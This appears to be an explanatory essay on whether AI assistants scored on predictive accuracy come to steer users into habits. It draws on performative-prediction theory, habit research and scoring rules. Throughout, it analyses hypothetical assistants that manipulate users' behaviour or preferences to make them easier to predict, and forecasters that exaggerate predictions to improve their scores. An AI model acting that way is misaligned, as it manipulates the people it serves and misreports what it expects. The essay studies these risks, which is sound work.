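# Does optimizing for predictive accuracy push AI assistants to cultivate user habits?

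## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI assistants increasingly act on forecasts about their users. A phone assistant suggests an app before the user looks for it, and one with calendar access may prepare notes for a meeting before anyone asks. Developers can judge these forecasts by their *predictive accuracy*, meaning how closely they match what the user then does.

An assistant's predictions can become more accurate because it gets better at forecasting or because its user becomes easier to predict. The assistant has some influence over how predictable the user is, because it sends reminders, makes suggestions and carries out tasks. The worry is that an assistant rewarded for accuracy will cultivate habits, since people acting from habit tend to do the same thing in the same situation.

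Suppose an assistant forecasts each morning whether its user will order lunch from the usual place at noon, and the user does so on 60 percent of working days. If the assistant knows nothing else, it does best by forecasting an order every day, and it is right 60 percent of the time. It could improve by learning what sets the other days apart, such as a lunch meeting in the calendar. It could also send a reminder at 11:55 each day with the usual order already filled in. If the user then orders on 95 percent of days, the same forecast is right 95 percent of the time, although the assistant has learned nothing about the user.

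### Where assistants predict people

Suggestions are the most familiar case. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes how a video platform trains a model on past behaviour to predict clicks or watch time, then recommends whatever the model rates highly. An assistant that puts a user's usual lunch order at the top of the screen works in much the same way.

A proactive assistant acts before anyone asks. *Proactive Computing* (2026) reserves the term "proactive" for systems that act on their forecasts, and treats a system that only predicts a user's future state as incomplete. During pauses in a conversation, ProAct, the assistant in *Anticipate and Learn* (2026), uses the dialogue and a stored memory to list what the user may need next. It then gathers material for the needs that seem worth the computing time, and a delivery rule determines whether it sends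 the result to the user immediately, queues it or stores it silently. Once the assistant sends a result, its forecast may start to affect the behaviour it predicted, an effect researchers call *performative prediction*.

Developers also build models of users themselves. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its prediction resembles what a phone user did next. They have also released a demonstration assistant that carries out the predicted actions itself.

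### Russell's argument and Zuboff's

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage quoted at length in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. Social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. Russell argues that changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" achieves this better than showing people what they already like, because the algorithm can then show them items they are likely to click. He says people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so moving users towards the extremes raises click-through. The company doesn't have to intend this, because the algorithm learns to alter its environment, including the user's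 mind, in whatever way raises its reward.

This claim is a deduction from the objective. The forum post accepts it for a sufficiently sophisticated system but doubts that it describes existing ones, because making people more predictable is hard, and any gain might be lost in the noise or be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) extends the worry from social media to machines built to help. Such a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. By subtly influencing the person's surroundings, it may also shape those wants "in directions that make them easier to satisfy", as culture and propaganda already do. For example, if a lunch assistant is judged by how many of its suggestions are accepted, it can do well more easily with a user who wants the same noodles every day.

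In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, describes firms that turn records of private experience into "prediction products" and sell them to businesses with a stake in what people will do next. Competition pushes these firms to make increasingly certain predictions. They first collect more data, then more varied data, from homes and cars as well as web pages, and about moods as well as purchases. When that is no longer enough, they find that the surest way to predict behaviour is to "intervene at its source and shape it". In a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview, *High tech is watching you*, Zuboff described the change as a shift from monitoring people to what data scientists call "actuating".

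According to Zuboff, Amazon learns people's living habits through its Alexa assistant and turns them into predictions that it sells to real-world services such as restaurant delivery. If the maker of the lunch assistant sells the restaurant a forecast that this user will order at noon, the maker has a stake in the user doing so. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) later put this idea of pushing behaviour towards its predicted value into statistical notation.

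Zuboff's evidence comes partly from people in the industry. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, for instance, said its technology could make five percent of people do something they otherwise would not have done. This is testimony that firms try to change behaviour, but it doesn't show whether any firm has done so to make a forecast accurate, which is a narrower and stranger motive than selling more.

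Neither Russell's argument nor Zuboff's is specifically about habit. Russell's mechanism is a change in what people want. Zuboff writes of "tuning", "herding" and conditioning. Conditioning, in which rewards strengthen a repeated response, is the closest of these to habit.

### Accuracy and engagement

The two arguments also concern different objectives, and conflating them causes much of the confusion. *Engagement* is how much and how often people use a product, measured by time, messages or return visits. Russell's click-maximizer has an engagement objective. Predictability helps it only as a means to more clicks, so a user who predictably never clicks is worthless to it. A seller of forecasts can profit from accuracy whatever the user does.

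Optimizing for engagement and optimizing for predictive accuracy can favour different users. Suppose that over 20 working days, one user orders lunch 14 times with no discernible pattern, while another orders every Monday and Wednesday and on no other day, for a total of eight orders. An engagement objective favours the first user, who orders more, but an accuracy objective favours the second, whose orders a simple rule predicts perfectly. An accuracy objective even gives a reason to suppress use. Pietro Micheli and Galit Shmueli, in an article for Warwick Business School, imagine a platform that sells forecasts of purchases. When the platform expects customers not to buy a product, it can keep its accuracy high by promoting the product less or recommending something else, which hurts the sellers who paid for the forecast.

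Real products often combine both objectives. A platform may train one component to predict clicks accurately, then use those predictions to choose the content that will attract the most clicks. Hardt and colleagues mention that a platform might reward video makers for consistency, which makes their audiences easier to predict, or recommend addictive material, which increases viewing. So if users of a product have acquired habits, that alone does not show that optimizing for accuracy caused them.

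The name for influence of this sort is *steering*: raising a score by changing the user's behaviour, as opposed to learning to predict it better. *Performative Prediction* (2023) separates steering from learning in one equation. Let φ be the model in use today and θ its replacement. D(φ) and D(θ) stand for the way people behave under each, and Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on behaviour D. The error of the new model after its release is then

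$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

Learning lowers Risk(θ, D(φ)), the error on people's existing behaviour. Steering lowers the quantity in brackets, the change in error that comes from people behaving differently. The lunch assistant with the 11:55 reminder forecasts an order every day. It would be wrong 40 percent of the time on the user's old behaviour, and it is wrong 5 percent of the time after the reminders begin. The equation becomes 0.05 = 0.40 + (0.05 − 0.40), so all of the improvement comes from steering.

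The equation is true by definition and doesn't show how often steering happens. Hardt and colleagues point out that a firm that can change behaviour can steer people "towards more predictable behavior", and they prove that the gain from steering is limited by how much the firm can change their behaviour. A firm with little influence over its users can hardly do better by steering them than by learning from the data it has.

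### What a habit is, and what resembles one

A *habit* is a learned link between a context and an action, which lets the context trigger the action with little deliberation. *Automaticity* is the degree to which an action starts without intention, attention or effort. *Self-Efficacy in Habit Building* lists four features that psychologists have traditionally attributed to automaticity: unawareness, non-intentionality, efficiency and uncontrollability. Complex everyday habits do not fully meet all four. Someone with a lunch habit, for example, still notices placing the order, but the arrival of noon prompts it before they think about what to eat.

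A habit can prompt someone to start an action or guide how they carry it out. *Investigating the relation between positive affective responses and exercise instigation habits* draws this distinction for exercise. Opening a delivery app at noon without deciding to is a habit of starting. Tapping through the same menu without thinking is a habit of execution, and a user can have it while still deciding each day whether to order. Only the habit of starting helps an assistant predict whether the user will order.

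A habit is not bad in itself. A habitual action takes less effort because it no longer depends on the goal that may have first motivated it, and *Creature of Habit* notes that this can help older adults whose cognition is declining. The same independence from goals makes a cultivated habit worrying, because the behaviour may outlast the reason for it.

Suppose four people each ordered from their usual place on 19 of the last 20 working days. The assistant's log is the same for all of them.

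One of the four people orders from habit. Another orders often because no other place delivers before the afternoon meeting, and each day this person checks the options and makes the same choice. *Creatures of habit*, a paper on clinicians' behaviour, makes the general point that frequent behaviour "is not necessarily habitual". Some actions become habits quickly, while others need long practice, so a count of past orders is a poor measure of how automatic the next one will be.

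A third person has a stable, considered preference. This user compared the nearby restaurants, settled on the best one, and would switch tomorrow if its price doubled. Such a preference differs from a habit in how the user would respond if circumstances changed, so the difference would not show in a month when they stayed the same.

The fourth is dependent, which fits lunch less naturally than long conversations with the assistant, but the distinction is the same. *The Addict in Us all* separates habits from the cravings that produce addiction and holds that either can influence a person without the other. Research on social media uses more specific signs. *Prolonged social media use is not fundamentally problematic*, based on a representative Hungarian sample, uses six, none of which is hours of use: preoccupation, a need for ever more use, use to cope with distress, failed attempts to cut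 down, distress when use is impossible, and conflict with the rest of life.

The log doesn't show these differences because they are differences in what causes the behaviour. As Jan De Houwer explains in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, everyday definitions of habit describe behaviour as frequent or persistent, whereas scientific ones also specify its cause. People reading a log may well guess that cause wrongly. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* cites circumstantial evidence that observers attribute habitual actions to plans and choices, though it leaves a proper test to future work. A product team could therefore sincerely report that users prefer something they have only got used to.

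A change of context offers a better clue to habit. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* notes that Facebook users posted less after the site was redesigned, especially those who had posted often. This would fit with the old layout having triggered their posts, but a redesign can also make posting less appealing to people who decide deliberately whether to post.

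### The four steps

In its strongest form, the claim requires no ill intent and no mention of habit anywhere in the assistant's design. An assistant earns reward for accurate forecasts and has some influence over the person it forecasts. Over many rounds of training and testing, the versions that survive are the ones that leave their users acting from habit. For this to happen, four things must hold:

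1. Habits make people more predictable.
2. The accuracy score pays for that predictability.
3. Training, or selection among versions of the assistant, passes the reward on to the system.
4. Building a habit beats cheaper means of raising the score.

Habits don't always make people more predictable. A habit ties an action to a context, so the assistant can predict the action only if it can predict the context. If a user orders lunch whenever a colleague stands up, the user is only as predictable as the colleague. A user with a firm, considered preference may also already act as regularly as someone with a habit. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that some of their phone users were easier to predict because they repeated similar tasks each day, but habit is only one possible cause of that repetition.

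The incentive to cultivate habits depends on how the developer scores forecasts. If the score counts correct forecasts, the assistant gets full credit for the increase from 60 to 95 percent. But a developer might instead credit the assistant only for beating a simple rule such as "the same as yesterday". The assistant could then gain almost nothing from a user who orders every day, because the rule already predicts that user's orders well.

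Even if changing users' habits would make an assistant's predictions more accurate, its training may not reward the change. An assistant trained only on last year's lunch records gets no credit for changing this year's lunches. Hardt and colleagues contrast such training on historical data with methods that take a model's own effects into account, for example by choosing between versions in randomized trials on live users. If a company tests the lunch assistant with and without the 11:55 reminder and keeps whichever version forecasts better, it will keep the reminder, even if nobody there asks why that version did better.

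The claim depends on an easily overlooked comparison between building habits and easier ways to predict what users will do. A habit takes repetition to build, while the assistant could read the user's calendar or ask at breakfast what they have planned. It could also change behaviour without changing habits or wants. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* gives the example of telling someone about a YouTube channel they had never heard of, which makes their later clicks easier to predict purely by giving them information. For lunch, the assistant could offer to set up a standing order, which would let it predict the meal accurately by the next day.

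## How habits form and whether they make people predictable

An assistant can gain accuracy from a user's habits only if they make the user easier to predict. There is reason to expect this because of how people learn to repeat actions. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of learning. In goal-directed learning, a person learns which action brings which outcome and acts to get that outcome. In habit learning, a person comes to associate a situation with an action, and the outcome is not part of the association. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* describes the two as happening at the same time. A rat that presses a lever for food learns that pressing brings food, and it also learns to press whenever it encounters the lever. With enough training, it keeps pressing even when it is full.

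Someone new to a lunch app orders noodles for a reason, such as being hungry. If they keep ordering at the same desk at the same hour, noon may begin to prompt the order whether or not the reason still applies. Why they kept ordering seems not to matter much. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* (Zhang, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) notes that enjoyment, an outside reward or even coercion can drive the early repetitions, and that researchers generally assume the link between circumstances and action builds up in the same way whatever the motive. An assistant could therefore build the habit just by getting someone to repeat the order in the same circumstances, without making them like noodles more.

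Deliberate choices depend on things an assistant often can't see, like how hungry the user is or whether they have tired of noodles. Habits make actions depend less on these things. *An app with brief behavioural support to promote physical activity*, the protocol for a trial with people who have had a cancer diagnosis, cites evidence that habits predict behaviour particularly on days when people's intentions are weaker than usual.

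Suppose the user who orders lunch on 60 percent of working days develops a habit that triggers the order automatically on half of all working days, and decides as before on the other half. The user will then order on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 percent of days, so a forecast of an order every day will be right 80 percent of the time instead of 60. This assumes that the assistant couldn't already predict which days the user would order. If it could, for example from the user's calendar, the habit would add little or nothing to its accuracy.

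### A formula for habit strength

*Habit strength* is a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how strongly a context triggers an action. In 2011 Klein and colleagues proposed a formula for how it changes with practice, which Zhang and colleagues write in essentially this form:

$$\text{HS}_{t+1} = \text{HS}_t - \text{HS}_t \times d + (1 - \text{HS}_t) \times \text{Beh}_t \times \text{Cue}_t \times g$$

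HS is habit strength at step t. Beh is 1 if the person performs the action and 0 if not, and Cue is 1 if the usual context is present. The decay rate d is the share of existing strength lost at each step. The gain rate g is the share of the remaining gap to 1 that a repetition closes. The idea comes from neuroscience, where a connection between two nodes in a network grows stronger when both are active at the same time.

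Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to records of toothbrushing, and in the first of their two studies the best values averaged d = 0.10 and g = 0.20. If those values held for lunch, a user who started with no habit and ordered every day would build one like this:

| Day | Strength lost | Strength gained | Habit strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.340 |
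| 3 | 0.034 | 0.132 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.648 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.666 |

The first order adds 0.20 to the habit's strength, and the tenth adds less than 0.01. Strength levels off at g/(g + d), or about 0.67, where each day's gain equals that day's loss. If the user then stops ordering, strength falls to 0.60 after one day and 0.23 after ten. The habit fades more slowly than it grew, taking a week to lose half its plateau strength after needing only two orders to gain that much.

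The formula multiplies behaviour by cue, so an order placed on a train at three in the afternoon does not strengthen the noon habit, which fades that day as if the user had ordered nothing. Some experimental evidence supports giving context this role. In *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment*, 95 university students spent six weeks building a new study habit. Some were told to keep to the same place and time of day, and the others to keep changing both. A stable context predicted greater automaticity, and the same pattern appeared in 308 habits that 218 people logged in a habit-building app.

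The formula has no term for how good the lunch was or what prompted the order, although Zhang and colleagues warn that app reminders can produce repetition while hindering the link to everyday cues. It also implies that each increase in how often a user orders adds less to habit strength than the last. If a user orders at random on a share p of days, habit strength settles, on average, at pg/(pg + d). With the toothbrushing values, that is 0.55 for someone who orders on 60 percent of days and 0.66 for someone who orders on 95 percent. If the 11:55 reminder raised a user's ordering from 60 to 95 percent of days, habit strength would rise by only about a fifth. On these numbers, most of the improvement in the forecast would come from the reminder itself and would disappear when the reminder stopped.

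### How long a habit takes

With the toothbrushing values, habit strength passes 95 percent of its plateau on the ninth day. Researchers who ask people how automatic an action feels find that habits take much longer to form.

Researchers usually measure habit strength with one of two questionnaires. The Self-Report Behavioural Automaticity Index, a shortened form of the twelve-statement Self-Report Habit Index, has four statements, including that the action is something "I do without thinking". People rate their agreement with each on a seven-point scale. Lally and colleagues (2010) had 82 volunteers fill in the longer questionnaire every day for twelve weeks while they took up an eating, drinking or exercise habit of their choice. According to *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a curve that rises and then levels off fitted the data well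 for 39 of the volunteers. The median time to reach 95 percent of the plateau was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254. The study lasted 84 days, so times longer than that are projections from the curve.

*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews 20 studies of health habits with a total of 2,601 participants. Only four of the studies reported how long a habit took to form. One was Lally's, with 66 days. A study of healthy eating found a median of 59 days and a range of 4 to 335, but only 23 percent of its participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. Students who stretched every day took an average of 106 days if they stretched in the morning and 154 if they stretched in the evening. In an earlier study by Lally, participants themselves estimated the time at 91 days. Singh and colleagues conclude that most health habits take two to five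 months to form, though they rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

These participants were trying to acquire the habits. Singh and colleagues also report that habits people chose for themselves grew stronger than habits a researcher assigned, which suggests that an assistant would have a harder time instilling a habit the user didn't ask for. But simple actions with a clear cue and an immediate reward become automatic more easily, and tapping "order" at noon is simpler than going for a run.

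The formula can reproduce Lally's median if both rates are much lower. With g = 0.03 and d = 0.015, a daily habit passes 95 percent of its plateau on day 66 and loses half its strength about 46 days after the person stops. Zhang and colleagues got their faster rates by choosing the values that best predicted the next day's brushing. The number they computed therefore follows recent behaviour closely, and it may be only weakly related to how automatic the brushing had become.

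Questionnaires also have problems, because they rely on people to report what they do without noticing. Defenders of the method reply that people only need to recognize the symptoms of a habit, such as having started something before they realized it. Buyalskaya and colleagues report that when researchers had people think aloud while answering, only 10 percent of the responses indicated a problem. But memory for frequent actions can be poor. In a study that logged 27 people's phones for 14 days, the number of times they checked their phones had no correlation with their scores on a questionnaire about problem phone use.

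*Investigating the relation between positive affective responses and exercise instigation habits* points out that the longer questionnaire asks about frequency and self-identity as well as automaticity, which is a further flaw for the present question. *Habit Formation in Wearable Activity Tracker Use Among Older Adults* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.46 between scores on a self-report habit index and how people ate and exercised. A correlation of that size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in behaviour (0.46 squared), the share that *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?* also gives. When the index asks how often people do something, its correlation with how often they do it overstates what automaticity contributes.

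### Testing for habit by spoiling the reward

The *reward devaluation test*, which came out of animal research, doesn't rely on self-report. The experimenter makes an outcome less valuable and sees whether the person or animal keeps doing what produced it. An action aimed at the outcome should drop off, while a habit should persist. Buyalskaya and colleagues describe the classic version, in which rats learned to press a lever for food pellets and the experimenters then mildly poisoned the pellets. Rats with a long-practised habit kept pressing. For the lunch user, the equivalent would be a new cook making the noodles taste bad.

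In a well-known experiment, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave people fresh or stale popcorn to eat while they watched a screen in a cinema or a meeting room. In the cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films tended to overeat even when it was stale. In the meeting room, people with an equally strong habit ate less when it was stale, and so did those who had to eat with their non-dominant hand. People with weak or moderate habits ate less of the stale popcorn in either place. The experiment is persuasive because staleness put off people with strong habits in one setting but not the other, as we would expect if habits are tied to context. However, it relied on people's own reports to measure how strong their habits were.

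Other human results have been hard to reproduce. In a brain-imaging study, participants learned to choose between abstract images that earned them different snacks. After long practice, they ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it, but kept choosing the image that earned it. Buyalskaya and colleagues write that other researchers could not replicate this, and that versions using money tokens instead of food have not worked reliably either. Buyalskaya's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Drivers of Repeated Behaviors in Field Data* (2021), cites de Wit and colleagues (2018) and Pool and colleagues (2021) for the same difficulty.

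One explanation is that an hour or so of choosing between images gives people too little practice. If so, the failures are weak evidence about a lunch habit that is six months old. The devaluation test may also be an imperfect measure of habit. Garr and Delamater (2019) trained some rats for 20 days and others for 60. The rats with more training pressed levers faster and more often, which are common signs of automaticity, yet both groups responded similarly to devaluation. An action can also persist after its reward has lost its value even if it doesn't depend on any particular context, in which case it isn't a habit in the sense used here.

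### Predictability in gyms and hospitals

Most of this research doesn't examine whether people with habits are easier to predict. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), by Buyalskaya and the same five colleagues, comes closest. It uses over 12 million gym check-ins from 24 Hour Fitness, an American chain, and over 40 million records of handwashing in hospitals. Radio tags tracked whether hospital staff washed their hands each time they entered or left a patient's room. An earlier version of the analysis, in Buyalskaya's thesis, covers 30,110 gym members, observed for a median of 1,525 days, and 3,124 hospital workers.

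The team fitted a separate model to each person. For a gym member, the probability of a visit on day t is

$$P(Y_t = 1) = \frac{e^{\beta_0 + S_t\beta_1}}{1 + e^{\beta_0 + S_t\beta_1}}$$

where S lists the circumstances of that day: the day of the week, the month, the time since the last visit, the number of visits in the past week and any current streak. The weights β₁ show how much each circumstance matters for this person. The team used a method called LASSO, which chooses the weights to fit the data but charges a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute sizes. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful circumstances to zero and leaves a short personal list of predictors.

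The team scored the models by *AUC*, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen day when the person went than to a randomly chosen day when they didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The thesis reports an average AUC of 0.768 for gym visits and 0.781 for handwashing on days not used to fit the models. It also shows the calendars of two members who went to the gym ten and nine times in March 2018. One has an AUC of about 0.95 and the other 0.546, barely better than chance.

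A model's AUC can differ widely from the share of its forecasts that are correct. If someone goes to the gym on 95 percent of days and skips the rest at random, a forecast of a visit every day is right 95 percent of the time, but no model can do better than an AUC of 0.5. Buyalskaya and colleagues excluded gym members who attended on more than 90 percent of days or fewer than 5 percent from their final analysis, because models of this kind work poorly when one outcome is rare. The same rule would have excluded the user who orders lunch on 95 percent of days, although an assistant scored on accuracy would score best with such users.

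To see how predictability developed, Buyalskaya refitted each gym member's model to the first two weeks of data, then the first four, then the first six and so on, and fitted a curve to the scores to estimate when predictability came within 5 percent of its ceiling. The median was 211 days for gym visits, and the middle half of members took between 85 and 597 days. Handwashing took a median of 14 shifts. The curve fitted well for only 45 percent of gym members and 33 percent of hospital workers. The published paper reports only that the gym habit took months and handwashing took weeks, while Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits* gives averages of about six months and a few weeks. Some hospital staff may already have had the habit when the records began, but the team assumed that the new badges disrupted old routines so much that staff had to rebuild them.

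The team treated a habit as formed once a person's predictability leveled off, so the link between habit and predictability is true by definition and doesn't prove that habits make people predictable. Buyalskaya says in the thesis that the data contain no measure of automaticity. A member who books the same class every Monday, and thinks about it each time, would look just as habitual as one who goes to the gym without thinking.

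The predictors may reflect something other than habit. The most important predictor of gym visits was the time since the last visit. For 76 percent of members, a visit was less likely after a longer gap. This could reflect a fading habit, but it could also reflect an injury or a long trip, since either causes a run of absences from which a model can predict another. The rising curves are ambiguous too. Each new model had more data to learn from than the one before, so some of the increase could come from the extra data rather than from people becoming more regular.

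The analysis also includes tests, independent of the definition, of whether predictable people respond less to a change in reward. The positive result comes from StepUp, a 28-day programme at the same gym chain that offered members reminders and rewards. More predictable gymgoers increased their attendance less. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Machine Learning Reveals About Forming a Healthy Habit* reports that members with an established habit were "much less sensitive" to the programme. The published abstract describes the result as consistent with earlier experiments on devaluation.

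The StepUp result is the best evidence so far that predictability and habit go together outside the laboratory, but it is indirect. A devaluation test lowers the reward, whereas StepUp raised it, and only slightly. According to *Forgoing earned incentives to signal pure motives*, a separate experiment with StepUp members, participants earned $2.04 on average. Someone with a considered plan to exercise on Mondays and Wednesdays might ignore two dollars as readily as someone acting from habit. The result also compares different people, who may differ in income or free time.

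Two further tests compared people with themselves, before and after their estimated date of habit formation, and neither found an effect. One, of 7,355 gym members, treated unexpectedly good or bad weather as a change in the value of going to the gym. The other looked at the last room of a hospital shift, on the theory that clean hands matter less to someone about to go home. Neither is a strong test, since nobody checked that the weather or the end of a shift changed the value of the behavior much. Still, the one positive result comes from comparing different people, not from following the same person over time.

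*Identifying App-Based Meditation Habits and the Associated Mental Health Benefits* uses data closer to what an assistant would have. People who opened a meditation app at similar times on consecutive days were more likely to use it later on, even after the analysis controlled for how often and how long they had used it. This finding matters most to a developer who wants engagement, because the regular timing predicted further use. The study also inferred that people had a habit from that regular timing.

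### Does measuring habit improve a forecast?

Zhang and colleagues tested the connection from the other direction. They computed each person's habit strength with Klein's formula and asked whether it helped to predict what the person did the next day. In their first study, 36 students and young graduates who normally brushed their teeth once a day tried to brush twice. In the second, 75 adults had the same target, along with a minimum of four minutes' brushing a day. Motion sensors on the toothbrushes recorded what they did for about three weeks. The researchers then compared several ways of forecasting the next day's brushing:

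| Basis for the forecast | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The more common outcome every time | 53% | 63% |
| Surveys of attitudes and automaticity | 63.2% | 66.1% |
| Share of all past days with brushing | 69.3% | 75.2% |
| Share of the last seven days with brushing | 68.1% | 77.6% |
| Computed habit strength and memory | 68.6% | 76.1% |

The model in the last row includes a second computed quantity, for how readily the person would remember to brush, but habit strength contributed far more to the forecasts. This model predicted better than the surveys in both studies. It had no reliable advantage over a simple count of past days, including when the researchers fitted the models on one study and tested them on the other.

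Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because computed habit strength is itself a summary of past behaviour, weighted towards recent days, so it contains little information that a count does not. They also assumed that everyone always brushed in the same context, and set the cue term to 1 throughout. That was reasonable for brushing in a bathroom, but it removed the only part of the formula that distinguishes a habit from a frequent action. Three weeks is also short compared with Lally's 66 days, so many participants may not have had much of a habit to measure.

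The result shows that a forecaster with a log of people's past behaviour gains little from an estimate of habit strength. It doesn't show whether those people would have been harder to forecast without their habits, because nobody compared the same person's predictability with and without a habit. An assistant could benefit from habits without representing them, because a model that predicts from past orders will pick up whatever regularity a habit creates.

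### Where habit and predictability come apart

In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, McCloskey and Johnson (2019) surveyed 459 people in the United States about 25 behaviours, from flossing to texting while driving. Frequency, stable context and reward were each independently associated with automaticity. The association with stable context was stronger for complex behaviours than for simple ones. McCloskey and Johnson suggest this is because people can easily do simple things in many places, so many different cues come to trigger them. Checking a phone, for example, is among the most automatic behaviours, yet the same person may do it while making coffee, in the bathroom and during lunch.

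How predictable that person is depends on what the assistant is trying to predict. It can safely predict that the person will check their phone in the next hour, but to predict the exact minute, it would need to know when they will next make coffee.

A habit can make forecasts worse if they rely on what people intend. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* gives the example of someone who sets out to make a healthy smoothie and absent-mindedly reaches for the coffee mug. An assistant that predicted a smoothie because the user's notes said "start smoothies" would have been wrong. The paper also cites evidence that habits weaken when their context changes. Students lost exercise, newspaper and television habits after moving to another university, and the lockdowns of spring 2020 disrupted exercise habits in France and Switzerland. A lunch forecast based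 on habit may therefore fail the week the user changes offices, whereas someone who simply likes noodles would look for the nearest place that sells them.

People can also be predictable without habits. McCloskey and Johnson cite a survey of 48 behaviours in which intentions predicted complex behaviours better than simple ones. An assistant may therefore best predict activities that take planning, such as a trip or a monthly dinner, by learning what the user intends to do. A user with a considered preference for one restaurant may also be as easy to predict as one with a lunch habit, so an accuracy score would reward an assistant just as much for helping a user decide what they prefer as for cultivating a habit.

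## Why accuracy scores favour predictable users

How much an assistant gains from a predictable user depends on how the developer scores its forecasts. Two common measures for probability forecasts are log loss and Brier loss, and lower is better for both. If an assistant forecasts an order with probability f, its log loss is −ln f when the user orders and −ln(1 − f) when the user doesn't. Its Brier loss is (1 − f)² when the user orders and f² when the user doesn't.

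Suppose an assistant knows the exact probability p that its user will order today, and reports it. Its expected losses are

$$\text{log loss} = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{Brier loss} = p(1-p)$$

For a user who is as likely to order as not, the best possible forecast has an expected log loss of 0.693 and an expected Brier loss of 0.25. For a user who orders with a probability of 95 percent, the figures are 0.199 and 0.0475. Nobody with the same information could improve on either forecast, yet the assistant with the regular user has less than a third of the log loss and less than a fifth of the Brier loss.

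The loss that even a perfect forecaster can't avoid is the *entropy* of the user's behaviour. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, separate it from the forecaster's own error, which they call the divergence. For Brier loss the split is

$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{(p-f)^2}_{\text{divergence}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

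An assistant that forecasts a 75 percent chance of an order for the user who orders on 95 percent of days is off by 20 percentage points, and its expected loss is 0.04 + 0.0475 = 0.0875. That is still only about a third of a perfect forecaster's expected loss on the 50/50 user.

Entropy is the same at 5 percent as at 95 percent, so the assistant gains just as much from a user who almost never orders as from one who almost always does. Entropy also depends on what the assistant knows. The user who orders only on Mondays and Wednesdays does so on 40 percent of working days, but for an assistant that knows the day of the week, the probability each morning is 0 or 1, so the entropy is zero.

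### When the forecast affects the outcome

Log loss and Brier loss are both *proper scoring rules*, which means a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting the probability it believes. If a user has a 60 percent chance of ordering whatever the assistant says, a forecast of 60 percent has an expected Brier loss of 0.24, while a forecast of 100 percent has an expected loss of 0.40. This guarantee assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. Boeken and colleagues note that the assumption appears explicitly in an early paper on scoring rules, from 1956.

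Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without that assumption. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once it has made the forecast. In some of their simulations, the true probability moves in a straight line with the forecast. Applied to lunch, this could mean that the user sees the forecast each morning and is somewhat swayed by it:

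$$q = 0.6 + s\,(f - 0.6)$$

Here q is the true probability of an order, and s is how far it moves for each point that the forecast moves. A forecast of 60 percent is honest whatever the value of s, and has a Brier loss of 0.240. The forecast with the lowest loss is different:

| Influence (s) | Best-scoring forecast | True probability | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% | 0.239 |
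| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

A small exaggeration improves the assistant's score because it lowers the entropy more than it raises the divergence. The divergence grows with the square of the gap between forecast and truth, while the entropy falls roughly in proportion to how far the user's behaviour moves. With little influence, the assistant gains almost nothing by exaggerating and stays nearly honest. At s = 0.5, it scores best by declaring an order certain, although the user will skip one day in five.

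Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, including ones where exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it expresses complete certainty. They also prove that, with two outcomes and Brier loss, this forecast can differ from the truth by at most half of s. In 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes, the distance between forecast and truth (the square root of the summed squared gaps) averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These cases are toy models, so we can't infer from them how strongly real people respond to forecasts.

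A different scoring rule can bring the forecaster as close to honesty as the developer likes if there are only two outcomes and the developer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, but it has to penalize errors near some probabilities vastly more than the same errors near others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the forecaster arbitrarily close to honesty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simpler class of rules for two outcomes, in a model that allows for audits.

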